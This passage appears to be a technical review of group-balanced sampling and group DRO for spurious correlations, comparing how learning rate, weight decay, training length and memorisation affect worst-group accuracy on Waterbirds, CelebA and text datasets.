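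Nagarajan and colleagues separate two reasons why a model might use a spurious feature. The statistical reason is that the feature agrees with the label in most training examples. To isolate it, they made two copies of a set of images, with an added feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They then repeated the first copy until it was ten times as common. Networks trained on this set relied more on the added feature than networks trained on equal copies, even though both sets contained the same distinct images. How often a model sees each kind of example therefore matters by itself, which is the reason for balancing groups.

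The other reason is geometric. A model needs smaller weights to fit a few examples than to fit many, so it can keep its weights small by using the spurious feature for the majority and a small correction for the exceptions. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that repeating an example does not change this, because it adds no new point to fit. Group-balanced sampling therefore removes the statistical reason but not the geometric one. In the linear model, the memorised margin of the small group acts as the small correction.

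A spurious weight is also slow to disappear. Nagarajan and colleagues show that gradients shrink as the loss falls, so later updates take a very long time to undo the first ones. They studied weights that a model learns from unbalanced data at the start of training, but the same should hold for a spurious weight learned later, if the model is by then confident on both groups.

In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Bolte and colleagues (2025) analyse how the majority dominates training. They split the total loss into a majority part and a minority part, and assume that the minority part has a small gradient and little curvature everywhere. Under that assumption, every point where training on all the data can settle lies close to one where training on the majority alone would settle. Almost everywhere else, a step that lowers the total loss also lowers the majority loss. In one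 experiment, where about 3 per cent of the images belonged to the minority, they trained a network on the majority alone and then on all the data. The second stage took 469 epochs on average, although the weights moved by only 0.6 per cent of their overall size.

These results concern ordinary training, where the majority dominates from the start because it has more examples. Balanced sampling enlarges the minority part of the loss, so the assumption that this part is small fails at first. Under cross-entropy, the gradient of an example is proportional to $r$ and its curvature to $r(1-r)$ in a linear model, and both become small once the model has fitted the example. A model that has memorised the small groups but is still unsure about the majority would therefore be in a position similar to ordinary training. The theorem still does not strictly apply, because it requires the minority part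 to be small for all parameter values, not just near the current ones.

Bayat and colleagues supply the other half of the argument, the loss of the training signal. They prove that a linear model trained in the ordinary way, with very small weight decay, behaves as it did in their experiment on artificial data. If the examples have private noise and the spurious feature is strong enough, the model classifies every training example correctly, but its predictions on new examples follow the spurious feature. In the proof, as in the two-group model, an example's memorised margin is proportional to its residual and to the squared length of its noise.

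One condition of the theorem looks too weak. It requires the number of noise dimensions to be much larger than the logarithm of the number of examples. For a million examples, 100 dimensions would arguably be enough, but a linear model with about 100 weights could not memorise 100,000 exceptions. The two-group model suggests a stricter requirement, that the number of noise dimensions grow in proportion to the size of the small group. The theorem is therefore more convincing for data with at least as many noise dimensions as exceptions.

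Measurements on Waterbirds support the idea that networks fit the small groups differently from the majority groups. Bayat and colleagues estimated self-influence, which is how much a model's confidence in a training example depends on having had that example in the training set. After ordinary training, self-influence was higher in the small groups than in the majority groups. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) found a similar pattern with a test that flags training images whose classification is fragile under small perturbations. The test flagged 71 per cent of landbirds on water and 70 per cent of waterbirds on land, against 7 per cent of landbirds on land and 4 per cent of waterbirds on water. The two small groups had almost the same rate, although one is more than three times the size of the other. Fragile fitting also occurs in the majority groups, which accounted for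 293 of the about 460 flagged images.

Bayat and colleagues also measured self-influence under group DRO, which uses balanced draws. It was somewhat lower than under ordinary training, especially for waterbirds on land, the group whose images the sampler repeats most. This seems to count against the idea that repetition leads to memorisation, but Bayat and colleagues tried only learning rates of 0.001 or less for their image models, while Deng and colleagues used 0.01 in the fast runs where group DRO did badly. The measurements show that group DRO can limit memorisation at low learning rates, but not whether it does so at 0.01.

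## Does faster training make the model rely on the spurious feature again?

In the one published comparison, group DRO did much worse on the small groups when it trained fast. But that comparison changed two settings at once, and results from other papers suggest the total amount of training matters more than its speed.

### What a smaller learning rate changes

To first order, training moves the model a distance proportional to the cumulative learning rate, which is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Training for 10 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and for 10,000 steps at 0.00001 both give a cumulative learning rate of 0.1, so the two runs move the model about equally far if the gradient stays roughly the same throughout.

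The fast and slow runs use very different amounts of data. On Waterbirds with a batch size of 128, a fast run of 10 steps uses about 9 per cent of the landbirds on land and repeats each waterbird on land about 6 times. A slow run of 10,000 steps uses each landbird on land about 91 times and each waterbird on land about 5,700 times. Every majority image therefore influences the model in the slow run, whereas the rest of the landbirds on land have no influence in the fast run.

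Missing those images does not necessarily do harm by itself. When Deng and colleagues trained a model on a subsample with only 56 landbirds on land, it reached 86.9 per cent worst-group accuracy, about the same as slow group DRO. They argue that problems start only when the model trains on the rest of the majority data after it has fitted the small groups.

### The published comparison

Deng and colleagues tested the argument on Waterbirds. They ran group DRO with its usual settings and again with the settings of Progressive Data Expansion, their method of gradually adding data to a balanced subset.

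| Method | Learning rate | Weight decay | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, slow | 0.00001 | 1 | 86.7 ± 0.6% | 93.2 ± 0.5% | 92 ± 4 |
| Group DRO, fast | 0.01 | 0.01 | 77.3 ± 2.0% | 97.1 ± 0.5% | 15 ± 15 |
| Progressive Data Expansion | 0.01 | 0.01 | 90.3 ± 0.3% | 92.4 ± 0.8% | 8.9 ± 1.8 |

Fast group DRO's accuracy fell by 9.4 points on the worst group and rose by 3.9 points on average. A model that relies more on the background would show this pattern. Deng and colleagues call the result similar to ERM, which reached 70.0 per cent on the worst group and 97.1 per cent on average in their runs. The average accuracies match, but fast group DRO was still about 7 points more accurate on the worst group.

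The experiment has several weaknesses as a test of the explanation. The fast run had a thousand times the learning rate and a hundredth of the weight decay, so either change could have caused the drop. Deng and colleagues give no loss curves for the separate groups. These would show whether the loss on the small groups fell first and whether the majority then supplied most of the gradient. The comparison also covers only one dataset. For CelebA, Deng and colleagues report group DRO only at a learning rate of 0.00001. For CivilComments, a set of online comments to be classified as toxic or not, both methods used that rate.

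Progressive Data Expansion, in the third row of the table, trained fast only at first. It used a learning rate of 0.01 on the balanced subset, then 0.0001 once it began adding data. In a separate test, Deng and colleagues varied only the second rate. Worst-group accuracy was 89.5 per cent at 0.00001, 90.3 at 0.0001 and 89.4 at 0.001, but 85.4 at 0.01, where results also varied much more between runs. This is their clearest evidence that a high learning rate can do harm when majority data is added. But the test did not use group-balanced batches, and its results below 0.01 give no reason to prefer slower training.

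### Why the usual learning rate is so small

The rate of 0.00001 comes from Sagawa and colleagues, who chose it because it was the highest learning rate at which training was still stable. They found that this limit depended on the weight decay because their networks used batch normalisation.

Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs to a standard mean and spread within each batch. Doubling all the weights that feed into it therefore leaves the network's predictions unchanged, and only their direction matters. When the weights are small, a step of a given length turns them further, and the gradient is also larger, so halving the weights makes each step turn them about four times as far. Strong weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, so training can become unstable unless the learning rate falls too.

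The chosen settings fit this account. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 with a penalty of 0.1, and a rate ten times smaller, 0.00001, with a penalty of 1. They tuned the learning rate for ERM and reused it for group DRO. ERM does not balance its batches, so the sampler cannot have been the reason for the small rate.

Instability might also explain part of the drop in the fast run. If the same trade-off held at a penalty of 0.01, the highest stable rate would be about 0.001, a tenth of the rate Deng and colleagues used. The best epoch of their fast runs varied widely, which would fit unstable training. But the first stage of Progressive Data Expansion used the same learning rate and weight decay and reached 86.0 per cent on the worst group, so these settings can work on a balanced subset, where every group has the same number of distinct images.

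### A fast run that worked

Sagawa and colleagues trained a group DRO model on Waterbirds for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.001, a hundred times the slow rate, with the ordinary weight decay of 0.0001. This fast run reached 86.0 per cent accuracy on the worst group, compared with 84.6 per cent for their slow run with strong weight decay. On CelebA, one epoch at a learning rate of 0.0001 reached 88.3 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent for the slow run.

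These results contradict the claim that training must be slow so that the model is trained on varied majority data first, because one epoch covers only about 29 per cent of the landbirds on land. They are compatible with the rest of the argument, since the Waterbirds run may have stopped before the model had fully fitted the small groups. The model's accuracy on the worst training group was 74.2 per cent, although that figure probably averages over the epoch and so includes mistakes from early in training.

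We can use the cumulative learning rate to compare this run with others. The table below lists it, calculated from the published settings, along with the share of landbirds on land that balanced draws would have covered. The batch sizes were 128 for Sagawa and colleagues, 64 for Deng and colleagues, and 2 and 4 for the two runs from Idrissi and colleagues.

| Run on Waterbirds | Learning rate | Weight decay | Epochs | Cumulative learning rate | Landbirds on land seen | Worst-group accuracy |
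|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.04 | 29% | 86.0% |
| Deng and colleagues, slow group DRO | 0.00001 | 1 | 92 | 0.07 | 100% | 86.7% |
| Idrissi and colleagues, balanced sampling | 0.00001 | 1 | 3 | 0.07 | 64% | 87.6% |
| Idrissi and colleagues, group DRO | 0.00001 | 1 | 6 | 0.07 | 87% | 87.1% |
| Deng and colleagues, fast group DRO | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15 | 11 | 99% | 77.3% |
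| Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 300 | 11 | 100% | 76.9% |

The first four runs moved by similar amounts and did about equally well, although their learning rates differed by a factor of 100 and they had seen from 29 to 100 per cent of the landbirds on land. The last two runs had a cumulative learning rate more than 150 times as high and did about ten points worse. Their results were close, despite a tenfold difference in learning rate and a hundredfold difference in weight decay.

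CelebA shows the same pattern. The cumulative learning rate was 0.13 in Sagawa and colleagues' one-epoch run, 0.30 in Deng and colleagues' slow group DRO run and 0.32 in Idrissi and colleagues' best balanced-sampling run. Worst-group accuracy was between 84.3 and 88.3 per cent in all three. When Sagawa and colleagues trained for 50 epochs at the same learning rate and weight decay, the cumulative learning rate rose to 6.4 and worst-group accuracy fell to 41.1 per cent.

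The comparison is rough because a cumulative learning rate measures how far a model moves only while its gradients stay about the same size, and they shrink as the loss falls. Most of the better runs were also selected for their worst-group accuracy on validation data, so their similar accuracies are less surprising than their similar stopping points. Even so, the simplest reading is that group-balanced training works until the model has moved a certain distance and then gets worse, whatever the learning rate.

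On this reading, a small learning rate mainly makes it easier to stop training in time. To stop at the same cumulative learning rate as their slow run, Deng and colleagues would have had to end the fast run after about 7 steps, or a tenth of an epoch. If they measured validation accuracy once per epoch, as is usual, the first measurement came after 75 steps, at about eleven times that cumulative rate. Early stopping could not then have selected a model from the good period, which had already ended.

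The amount of movement cannot be the whole explanation, because subsampled data allows much more of it. The best subsampling run by Idrissi and colleagues had a cumulative learning rate of about 1 and reached 89.1 per cent worst-group accuracy. The first stage of Progressive Data Expansion had a cumulative learning rate of about 5. Something about balanced draws from the full dataset makes further training harmful, and unequal memorisation is a good candidate. The evidence therefore fits Deng and colleagues' claim that repetition leads the model to fit the small groups too soon, but it fits their conclusion that slow training is the remedy less well.

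### Which learning rates tuning selects

Idrissi and colleagues offer broader evidence because they tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each method on each dataset. They tried 50 random combinations of settings each time, with learning rates of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001, and selected the model with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
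|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Group-balanced sampling | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Subsampling | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Group DRO | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

Group-balanced sampling did best at the lowest available learning rate on all four datasets, while subsampling did best at ten times that rate. This is expected if repeating small groups makes fast training risky. It is also the strongest evidence linking group-balanced sampling to slow training, because the comparison covers both images and text and does not tie the learning rate to the weight decay.

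Two results weaken the idea that repetition determines the best learning rate. Tuning selected higher rates for group DRO on the two text datasets, although in its original form group DRO draws the same balanced batches. On MultiNLI, the largest group is 44 times the size of the smallest, not far from the ratio in CelebA, yet group DRO did well at 0.0001. Tuning also selected the same low rate for balanced sampling on CivilComments, where the ratio is only about 12. If repetition determined the best rate, CivilComments should tolerate faster training, though a grid with only three values might not reveal the difference, and the best rate could even lie below 0.00001.

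The third problem is that Idrissi and colleagues could select a model only at the end of an epoch. With Waterbirds batches of two, one epoch at a learning rate of 0.001 gives a cumulative learning rate of 2.4, far above the 0.07 at which balanced sampling did best. Larger batches would have allowed a higher rate, but with small batches only the lowest rate let them stop early enough. So their preferred settings may reflect a limit on the amount of training as much as a limit on its speed.

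*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) instead repeats the training images that an ordinary model gets wrong after a limited number of epochs. It trains a second model on a dataset in which those images appear many times and all others once. On Waterbirds, the best repetition factor was 100, and the repeated set contained 87.5 per cent of the waterbirds on land but hardly any landbirds on land. The second model therefore saw most waterbirds on land 100 times as often as a typical landbird on land, compared with 62.5 times under group-balanced sampling.

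This method also did best at a learning rate of 0.00001 on both Waterbirds and CelebA, while ERM did best at 0.001 and 0.0001 respectively. However, Liu and colleagues did not tune the learning rate separately from weight decay. They tried three pairs of values from the work of Sagawa and colleagues, which combined 0.00001 only with the strongest weight decay. The method may therefore have done best at 0.00001 because of the strong weight decay rather than the small learning rate. On the two text datasets, they fixed the learning rate in advance.

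These choices all depend on having a validation set large enough to show when accuracy on the small groups starts to fall. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested correction methods under harder conditions. Most of their datasets had 800 training images, with only 8 in each small group, and 200 validation images, with only 2 in each. Validation accuracy on a small group could only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, which is too coarse to identify a brief period of good performance during training. They concluded that the shortage of small-group images made model selection unreliable.

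Delzer and Bender also used group DRO in an unusual way. They first trained an ordinary model for up to 300 epochs, kept the version with the best validation accuracy, and only then applied group DRO to it. Such a model has already learned from the majority data, so the majority should have low residuals from the first balanced batch, and the sequence that Deng and colleagues describe could hardly occur. If Deng and colleagues' explanation is right, group DRO should tolerate a higher learning rate when it starts from a trained model than when it starts afresh. Delzer and Bender were comparing correction methods and did not set out to test this.

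### When large learning rates help

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues found that higher learning rates instead made models rely less on spurious features. They used ordinary training without balancing, and in most experiments they kept the learning rate constant until the model classified every training example correctly. They tested increasingly high rates until training diverged or accuracy collapsed.

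Their datasets included coloured digits, where colour predicted the digit in 97.5 per cent of training images, and pairs of digits, where a bright digit was the spurious feature and a dim one determined the label. Across several network designs, accuracy on test data without the spurious correlation generally rose with the learning rate. Barsbey and colleagues found a similar effect on worst-group accuracy in CelebA with a larger pretrained network, and reported similar results for Waterbirds.

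The proposed explanation is that a high learning rate reduces reliance on the spurious feature by making the network's mistakes more confident. A network usually learns the spurious feature first, and a high learning rate makes its outputs grow quickly. It then becomes very confident in the wrong label for examples where the spurious feature is misleading. These examples have large losses and dominate the gradient, which pushes the network away from the spurious feature. With a low learning rate, this push is weaker, and the network can keep the spurious feature while it memorises those examples.

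Suppose that a model uses only the background in Waterbirds, with a margin of $k$ on majority images and $-k$ on small-group images. Each small-group residual is then $e^k$ times as large as a majority residual. In ordinary training, 95 per cent of images come from majority groups, so the small groups have the larger summed residual once $e^k$ exceeds 19, which is when the model is more than 95 per cent confident. At $k = 6$, the small groups make up 5 per cent of the images but more than 95 per cent of the summed residuals. Large steps can carry the model past the point where the two sums are equal, and the small-group images then push it back.

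Group-balanced sampling needs this effect less. When the small groups fill half of each batch, they outweigh the majority as soon as $k$ is above zero, provided the model has not memorised them. A high learning rate adds little to that correction, but it makes each repeated image change the model more every time it appears. The findings of Barsbey and colleagues can therefore be true of ordinary training even if fast training is harmful with group-balanced sampling.

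These results show that fast training does not always favour spurious features or memorisation. All the models fitted the exceptions in the training data, but those trained at higher learning rates did so in a way that carried over better to new examples. The evidence for the proposed mechanism is less direct. Across runs, accuracy rose with the peak share of the batch loss that came from the exceptions, but this correlation does not show that the confident mistakes caused the improvement. Barsbey and colleagues describe their account as far from complete.

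### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive test would vary the learning rate and the number of distinct majority images separately. In a normal run they change together, because training at a lower learning rate draws more images to make the same progress. Two changes to the sampler would separate them.

At a low learning rate, such as 0.0001, the sampler could reuse each set of 32 majority images, for example of landbirds on land, for 100 steps before drawing the next. The model would then take small steps but see no more distinct majority images than a model trained at 0.01. At the high rate, each step could instead use the average gradient over all majority images, so the model would see all the majority data at every step. In both cases, the sampler would draw from the small groups as usual.

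Together with the two normal runs, this gives four combinations. Weight decay should be the same in all of them, and low enough for training to be stable at 0.01. The group weights should stay fixed, so that the adjustments made by group DRO do not interfere. The explanations predict different results:

| Learning rate | Distinct majority images | If unseen majority data does the harm | If large steps do the harm | If only the amount of training matters |
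|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Few | Poor | Poor | Same in all four |
| 0.01 | All | Good | Poor | Same in all four |
| 0.0001 | Few | Poor | Good | Same in all four |
| 0.0001 | Many | Good | Good | Same in all four |

The runs would have to be compared at equal cumulative learning rates, with the first measurements at a learning rate of 0.01 taken after a few steps instead of a full epoch. They should continue until the cumulative learning rate reaches about 11, where the published runs had lost much of their accuracy on the worst group. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and a batch size of 128, that takes about 2,900 epochs, which is long but feasible for 4,795 images. Recording each group's average residual during training would also show whether the small groups are fitted first and whether worst-group accuracy starts to fall when that happens.

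## Is slow training enough, or is regularisation needed as well?

A small learning rate makes a model take more steps to memorise the small groups, but does not prevent it from doing so. Worst-group accuracy eventually falls unless training stops in time or something limits how closely the model can fit its examples.

### Why a smaller learning rate only delays the problem

Small steps let a model learn from all the majority data, but the average gradient over many batches still favours memorising the small groups. The two-group linear model follows this average exactly, and the memorised margin for its small group initially grows 62.5 times as fast as the majority's, however small the learning rate.

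When $S = 400$, $c = 1$ and $s = 5$, the model ends up misclassifying new small-group examples. Early in training it still classifies them correctly, because the core weight starts growing first. In a numerical solution of the equations, where time $t$ is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, the margin of a new small-group example peaks at about $t = 0.14$ and turns negative at about $t = 0.33$. Reaching $t = 0.33$ takes 33 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and 33,000 steps at 0.00001. The failure comes long before the fit is complete, when the model gives the right label of a small-group training example a probability of only 63 per cent.

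The end point of training does not depend on the learning rate either. Idrissi and colleagues point out that unregularised logistic regression on separable data converges to the maximum-margin classifier, whose decision boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Drawing some examples more often does not change this classifier, so balanced sampling and ERM both reach it if they run for long enough. In the two-group case above, its spurious margin is 1.6 times its core margin. Subsampling can lead to a different classifier because it removes examples that the classifier would otherwise have to fit. The result covers only linear models, and convergence is so slow that a real run may stop far short of this end point.

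Weight decay, unlike a small learning rate, changes the end point. With a strong penalty $\lambda$ in the two-group model, training settles at approximately

$$c\,w_c \approx \frac{c^2}{2\lambda}, \qquad s\,w_s \approx \frac{s^2 S}{32\lambda^2}\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{small}}} - \frac{1}{n_{\text{maj}}}\right)$$

Doubling the penalty halves the core margin but divides the spurious margin by four. The spurious margin shrinks faster because it depends on a gap between the residuals, and the penalty narrows that gap by limiting memorisation. In the same case as before, the model classifies new small-group examples correctly once $\lambda$ exceeds about 4.2. At that penalty, however, it assigns a probability of less than 60 per cent to the correct labels of its training examples.

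### Group DRO with standard and strong weight decay

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM and group DRO under ordinary weight decay, training until the models fitted the data, and under much stronger weight decay. The table gives worst-group accuracy in training and testing.

| Dataset | Weight decay | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.0001 | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
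| Waterbirds | 1 | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| CelebA | 0.0001 | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | 0.1 | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |

With ordinary weight decay, both ERM and group DRO fitted nearly every training example. A model with almost no loss on any example also has almost no loss on its worst group, so group DRO had nothing left to correct. On CelebA it did no better than ERM. On Waterbirds it still led ERM by 17 points even after 300 epochs, so the two methods had not learned the same model there.

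With strong weight decay, the models could no longer fit all the training data. ERM lost accuracy on the small groups, which contribute little to its average loss. Group DRO could not give up accuracy on those groups, and its worst-group test accuracy rose by 7.7 points on Waterbirds and 45.6 on CelebA.

The runs with strong weight decay also used much smaller learning rates. On Waterbirds, 300 epochs at the smaller rate give a cumulative learning rate of about 0.11, compared with 11 in the standard run. The smaller total is close to the range in which other group DRO runs did well, so much of the improvement may have come from changing the weights less.

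Strong weight decay is not always necessary. Idrissi and colleagues' best group DRO model for CelebA used the ordinary weight-decay penalty of 0.0001, and reached 86.9 per cent accuracy on the worst group by stopping after about 15 epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001. On the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues tried seven penalties from 0.01 to 10, and none did better than no penalty. Stopping after 3 epochs instead of 20 raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 66.4 to 77.7 per cent.

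Too strong a penalty also does harm. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, found that group DRO failed altogether on CelebA with a penalty of 1, the value that Sagawa and colleagues used for Waterbirds. They suggest that such a penalty destabilises the alternating updates to the model and the group weights. On Waterbirds, their group DRO run became unstable after about 100 epochs. Its worst-group validation accuracy swung up and down while its training accuracy stayed close to 100 per cent.

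### The gap that strong weight decay leaves

Even in the strongly penalised Waterbirds run, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. The smallest group had the lowest test accuracy, at 84.6 per cent, so its training accuracy must have been 100 per cent. The model still fitted all 56 waterbirds on land despite a very small learning rate and a penalty ten thousand times the usual one, and its remaining training errors were in other groups.

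Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this gap by adding a term to each group's loss that depends on the group's size:

$$\min_\theta \max_g \left( L_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right)$$

The constant $C$ is set by tuning. The term roughly estimates how much higher a group's loss will be on new examples than on its training examples, and the square root comes from standard bounds on that difference. At $C = 2$, the best value for Waterbirds, the term adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for landbirds on land. Group DRO therefore keeps giving weight to the smallest group until its training loss is about 0.23 lower than the largest group's.

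This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent but lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent. On CelebA, where the gaps varied less between groups, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7 to 87.8 per cent. At $C = 4$ on Waterbirds, the correction was too strong, and the small groups gained at the expense of the large ones.

It may seem odd that a model which already fits the smallest group too closely should improve when training pushes it to fit that group better still. The two-group model suggests a reason. When both groups have the same training loss, the spurious margin settles near half the gap between the memorised margins. If the small group must instead have a total margin larger by $\delta$, the result becomes

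$$s\,w_s \approx \frac{q_{\text{small}} - q_{\text{maj}} - \delta}{2}$$

Requiring a lower loss on the small group offsets the part of its margin that comes from memorisation and will be missing on new examples. This works only while the losses are well above zero. For the smallest group's loss to be 0.23 lower than the largest group's, the largest group's loss must be at least 0.23, and a loss of 0.23 corresponds to a probability of about 79 per cent for the right label. The adjustment therefore needs a limit on how closely the model fits the training data.

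Balanced sampling with fixed weights also did well when Sagawa and colleagues tuned the weight decay and the stopping epoch. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.0 per cent on Waterbirds and 83.3 per cent on CelebA. Group DRO, whose adjustment they could also tune, reached 91.4 and 88.9 per cent.

### Balanced sampling peaks early

Idrissi and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall of worst-group accuracy with a linear classifier on artificial data. Each example had a core feature, a spurious feature four times as strong and 1,200 noise features. The core feature alone was enough to classify nearly every example correctly.

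ERM memorised the exceptions, as in the similar experiment by Bayat and colleagues, and did badly on the worst group. With subsampling, the model learned the core feature. Balanced sampling also reached good worst-group accuracy within the 100 training steps, but lost it as training continued unless training was carefully stopped early.

The same thing happened in real networks. Idrissi and colleagues averaged the training curves of the five best runs for each method on each dataset. Worst-group test accuracy peaked early and then declined under balanced sampling and group DRO, while subsampling was more stable, most clearly on Waterbirds. On the two image datasets, all five of the best balanced-sampling runs used a learning rate of 0.00001, so their accuracy declined even though they trained slowly.

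To measure how much each method depended on regularisation, Idrissi and colleagues then selected models only from runs with a weight decay of 0.0001 and no early stopping. They did not restrict the learning rate. The table shows worst-group accuracy averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

| Method | Full choice of models | Weak regularisation only | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
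| ERM | 73.5% | 64.1% | 9.4 |
| Class-balanced sampling | 76.2% | 69.7% | 6.5 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6% | 61.1% | 8.5 |
| Group-balanced sampling | 78.4% | 66.4% | 12.0 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 77.3% | 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 70.2% | 10.3 |

Group-balanced sampling lost the most, although its settings still allowed slow training. This is the most direct evidence that a small learning rate is not enough. However, each method started with only 50 combinations of settings, and few of them can have combined the lowest learning rate with the weakest penalty.

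ERM lost almost as much as group DRO, so training without balanced batches can also depend on regularisation. Group subsampling is the clear exception. As in the linear model, memorisation seems to do little harm when every group has the same number of distinct examples. Discarding data cannot explain the exception, because class subsampling also discards data and lost 8.5 points. Class subsampling makes the two classes equal in size but leaves the groups within them unequal.

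Without strong regularisation, group-balanced sampling also did 3.3 points worse than class-balanced sampling, which repeats the smallest groups much less. The difference is small, but it is in the direction that repetition would produce.

### A collapse under class balancing

LaBonte and colleagues studied how balancing affects networks trained for longer than usual. They balanced classes rather than groups, so in CelebA, for example, their sampler drew equal numbers of blond and non-blond people without regard to gender. They fine-tuned pretrained image networks on Waterbirds and CelebA and a pretrained language model on CivilComments, without early stopping, until the models fitted almost all the training data. They compared class-balanced sampling with ordinary training and with class subsampling, using three random seeds.

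On CelebA and CivilComments, class-balanced sampling first raised worst-group accuracy, but by the end of training it was no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues call this drop a "catastrophic collapse". They believe the models overfitted the small group within the smaller class, such as the blond men in CelebA, whose images the sampler draws far more often than ordinary training would, but they did not measure memorisation directly. Well-timed early stopping appeared to prevent most of the drop.

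LaBonte and colleagues trained their image networks on randomly flipped and cropped copies, so a model can apparently overfit a small group even when the repeats are not identical. The initial learning rate was only 0.00001, with a weight decay of 0.0001. That rate would be slow for the runs by Sagawa and colleagues, but LaBonte and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each step according to the size of recent gradients. This rate can change a model's weights much more under AdamW than under plain gradient descent, so the collapse does not show that training at the same rate would fail with other optimisers.

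Waterbirds did not collapse, and the number of exposures does not explain why. These figures follow from the published settings:

| Dataset | Smallest group in the smaller class | Exposures per example | Updates to the model | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 215 | 15,000 | No |
| CelebA | Blond men | 67 | 102,000 | Yes |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments that mention no identity group | 88 | 168,000 | Yes |

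The Waterbirds model saw each example of its smallest group about three times as often as the CelebA model did, but it made only about a seventh as many updates. This fits the idea that the amount of training matters more than how often the model sees each example, but class imbalance could also explain it. LaBonte and colleagues note that the two datasets where the collapse occurred have more unequal classes, with ratios of nearly 6 to 1 and 8 to 1, compared with about 3 to 1 in Waterbirds.

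It is hard to predict from these results how group-balanced sampling would behave. Class balancing leaves the spurious correlation in the batches. In a class-balanced CelebA batch, about 47 per cent of the images show blond women and 3 per cent show blond men, so guessing hair colour from gender alone would be right 71 per cent of the time. In a group-balanced batch it would be right half the time. Class balancing therefore pushes the model to use gender from the start, and memorising the blond men removes the main training signal against doing so. Group balancing removes that initial push, but it draws each blond man nearly nine times as often as class balancing does. A collapse could therefore come either earlier or later than it did for LaBonte and colleagues.

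### When memorising rare examples helps

So far memorisation has appeared only as something to prevent. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that a model often has to memorise rare examples to get close to the lowest possible error. His definition compares two models, one trained with a given example and one trained without it:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{right label for } x_i \mid \text{trained with } i] - \Pr[\text{right label for } x_i \mid \text{trained without } i]$$

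The argument assumes that each class is a mixture of many subpopulations, such as different species photographed in different conditions, and that many of them are so rare that some appear only once in the training data. If the rest of the data doesn't indicate the label of such an example, the model can get it right only by memorising it. Some of these single examples are outliers that will never recur, while others come from subpopulations that will appear in testing. Nothing in the training data distinguishes the two kinds, so the best policy is to memorise them all.

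Feldman also estimated the added error from not fitting rare examples, for a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the $i$-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17 per cent of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation, and a model that does not fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the best achievable.

Sagawa and colleagues' ERM results fit this argument. When strong weight decay stopped ERM from fitting the small groups, worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 60.0 to 21.3 per cent, although the smaller learning rate may have contributed. Feldman likewise expects limits on memorisation to harm rare subgroups most. Regularisation without balancing can therefore lower accuracy on the groups it is meant to help.

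In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a network cannot memorise. They gave every training image an arbitrary extra label and added a second output layer to predict it. Since these labels follow no pattern, the layer can predict them only if the network's internal features preserve details that identify single images. Becker and colleagues then penalised features that allowed these predictions.

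On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, suppressing memorisation raised test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5 per cent. The benefit disappeared when the network was trained on small fractions of the data. On CIFAR-100, a much smaller collection, suppression lowered test accuracy, partly because some test images are near-copies of training images, so memorisation helps classify them. On a version of ImageNet with classes of deliberately unequal size, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than about 80 training images.

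That threshold does not apply to the smallest Waterbirds group, the 56 waterbirds on land, because they share a label with 1,057 waterbirds on water, which also show the model what waterbirds look like. A class with only 56 images would have no other source of information about its label. Feldman's argument applies only when the model cannot work out an example's label from the rest of the data, and for most of these images it could. He adds that when a subpopulation has many other examples, memorising a mislabelled one is unnecessary and may do harm. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the case for memorisation to new combinations of rare features, but in Waterbirds both the birds and the backgrounds are common, and only the combination is rare.

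Feldman's argument may still apply within a group. If only one of the 56 images shows a particular species, fitting that image could help the model recognise other birds of the species, as long as it uses the bird and not the leaves behind it. Feldman would count this as memorisation if the model needed to train on the image to classify it correctly. It would not be memorisation in the narrower sense that matters for balanced sampling, because the details would carry over to new images. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "memorisation" means. Becker and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.08 between their measure of memorisation and one based on Feldman's definition.

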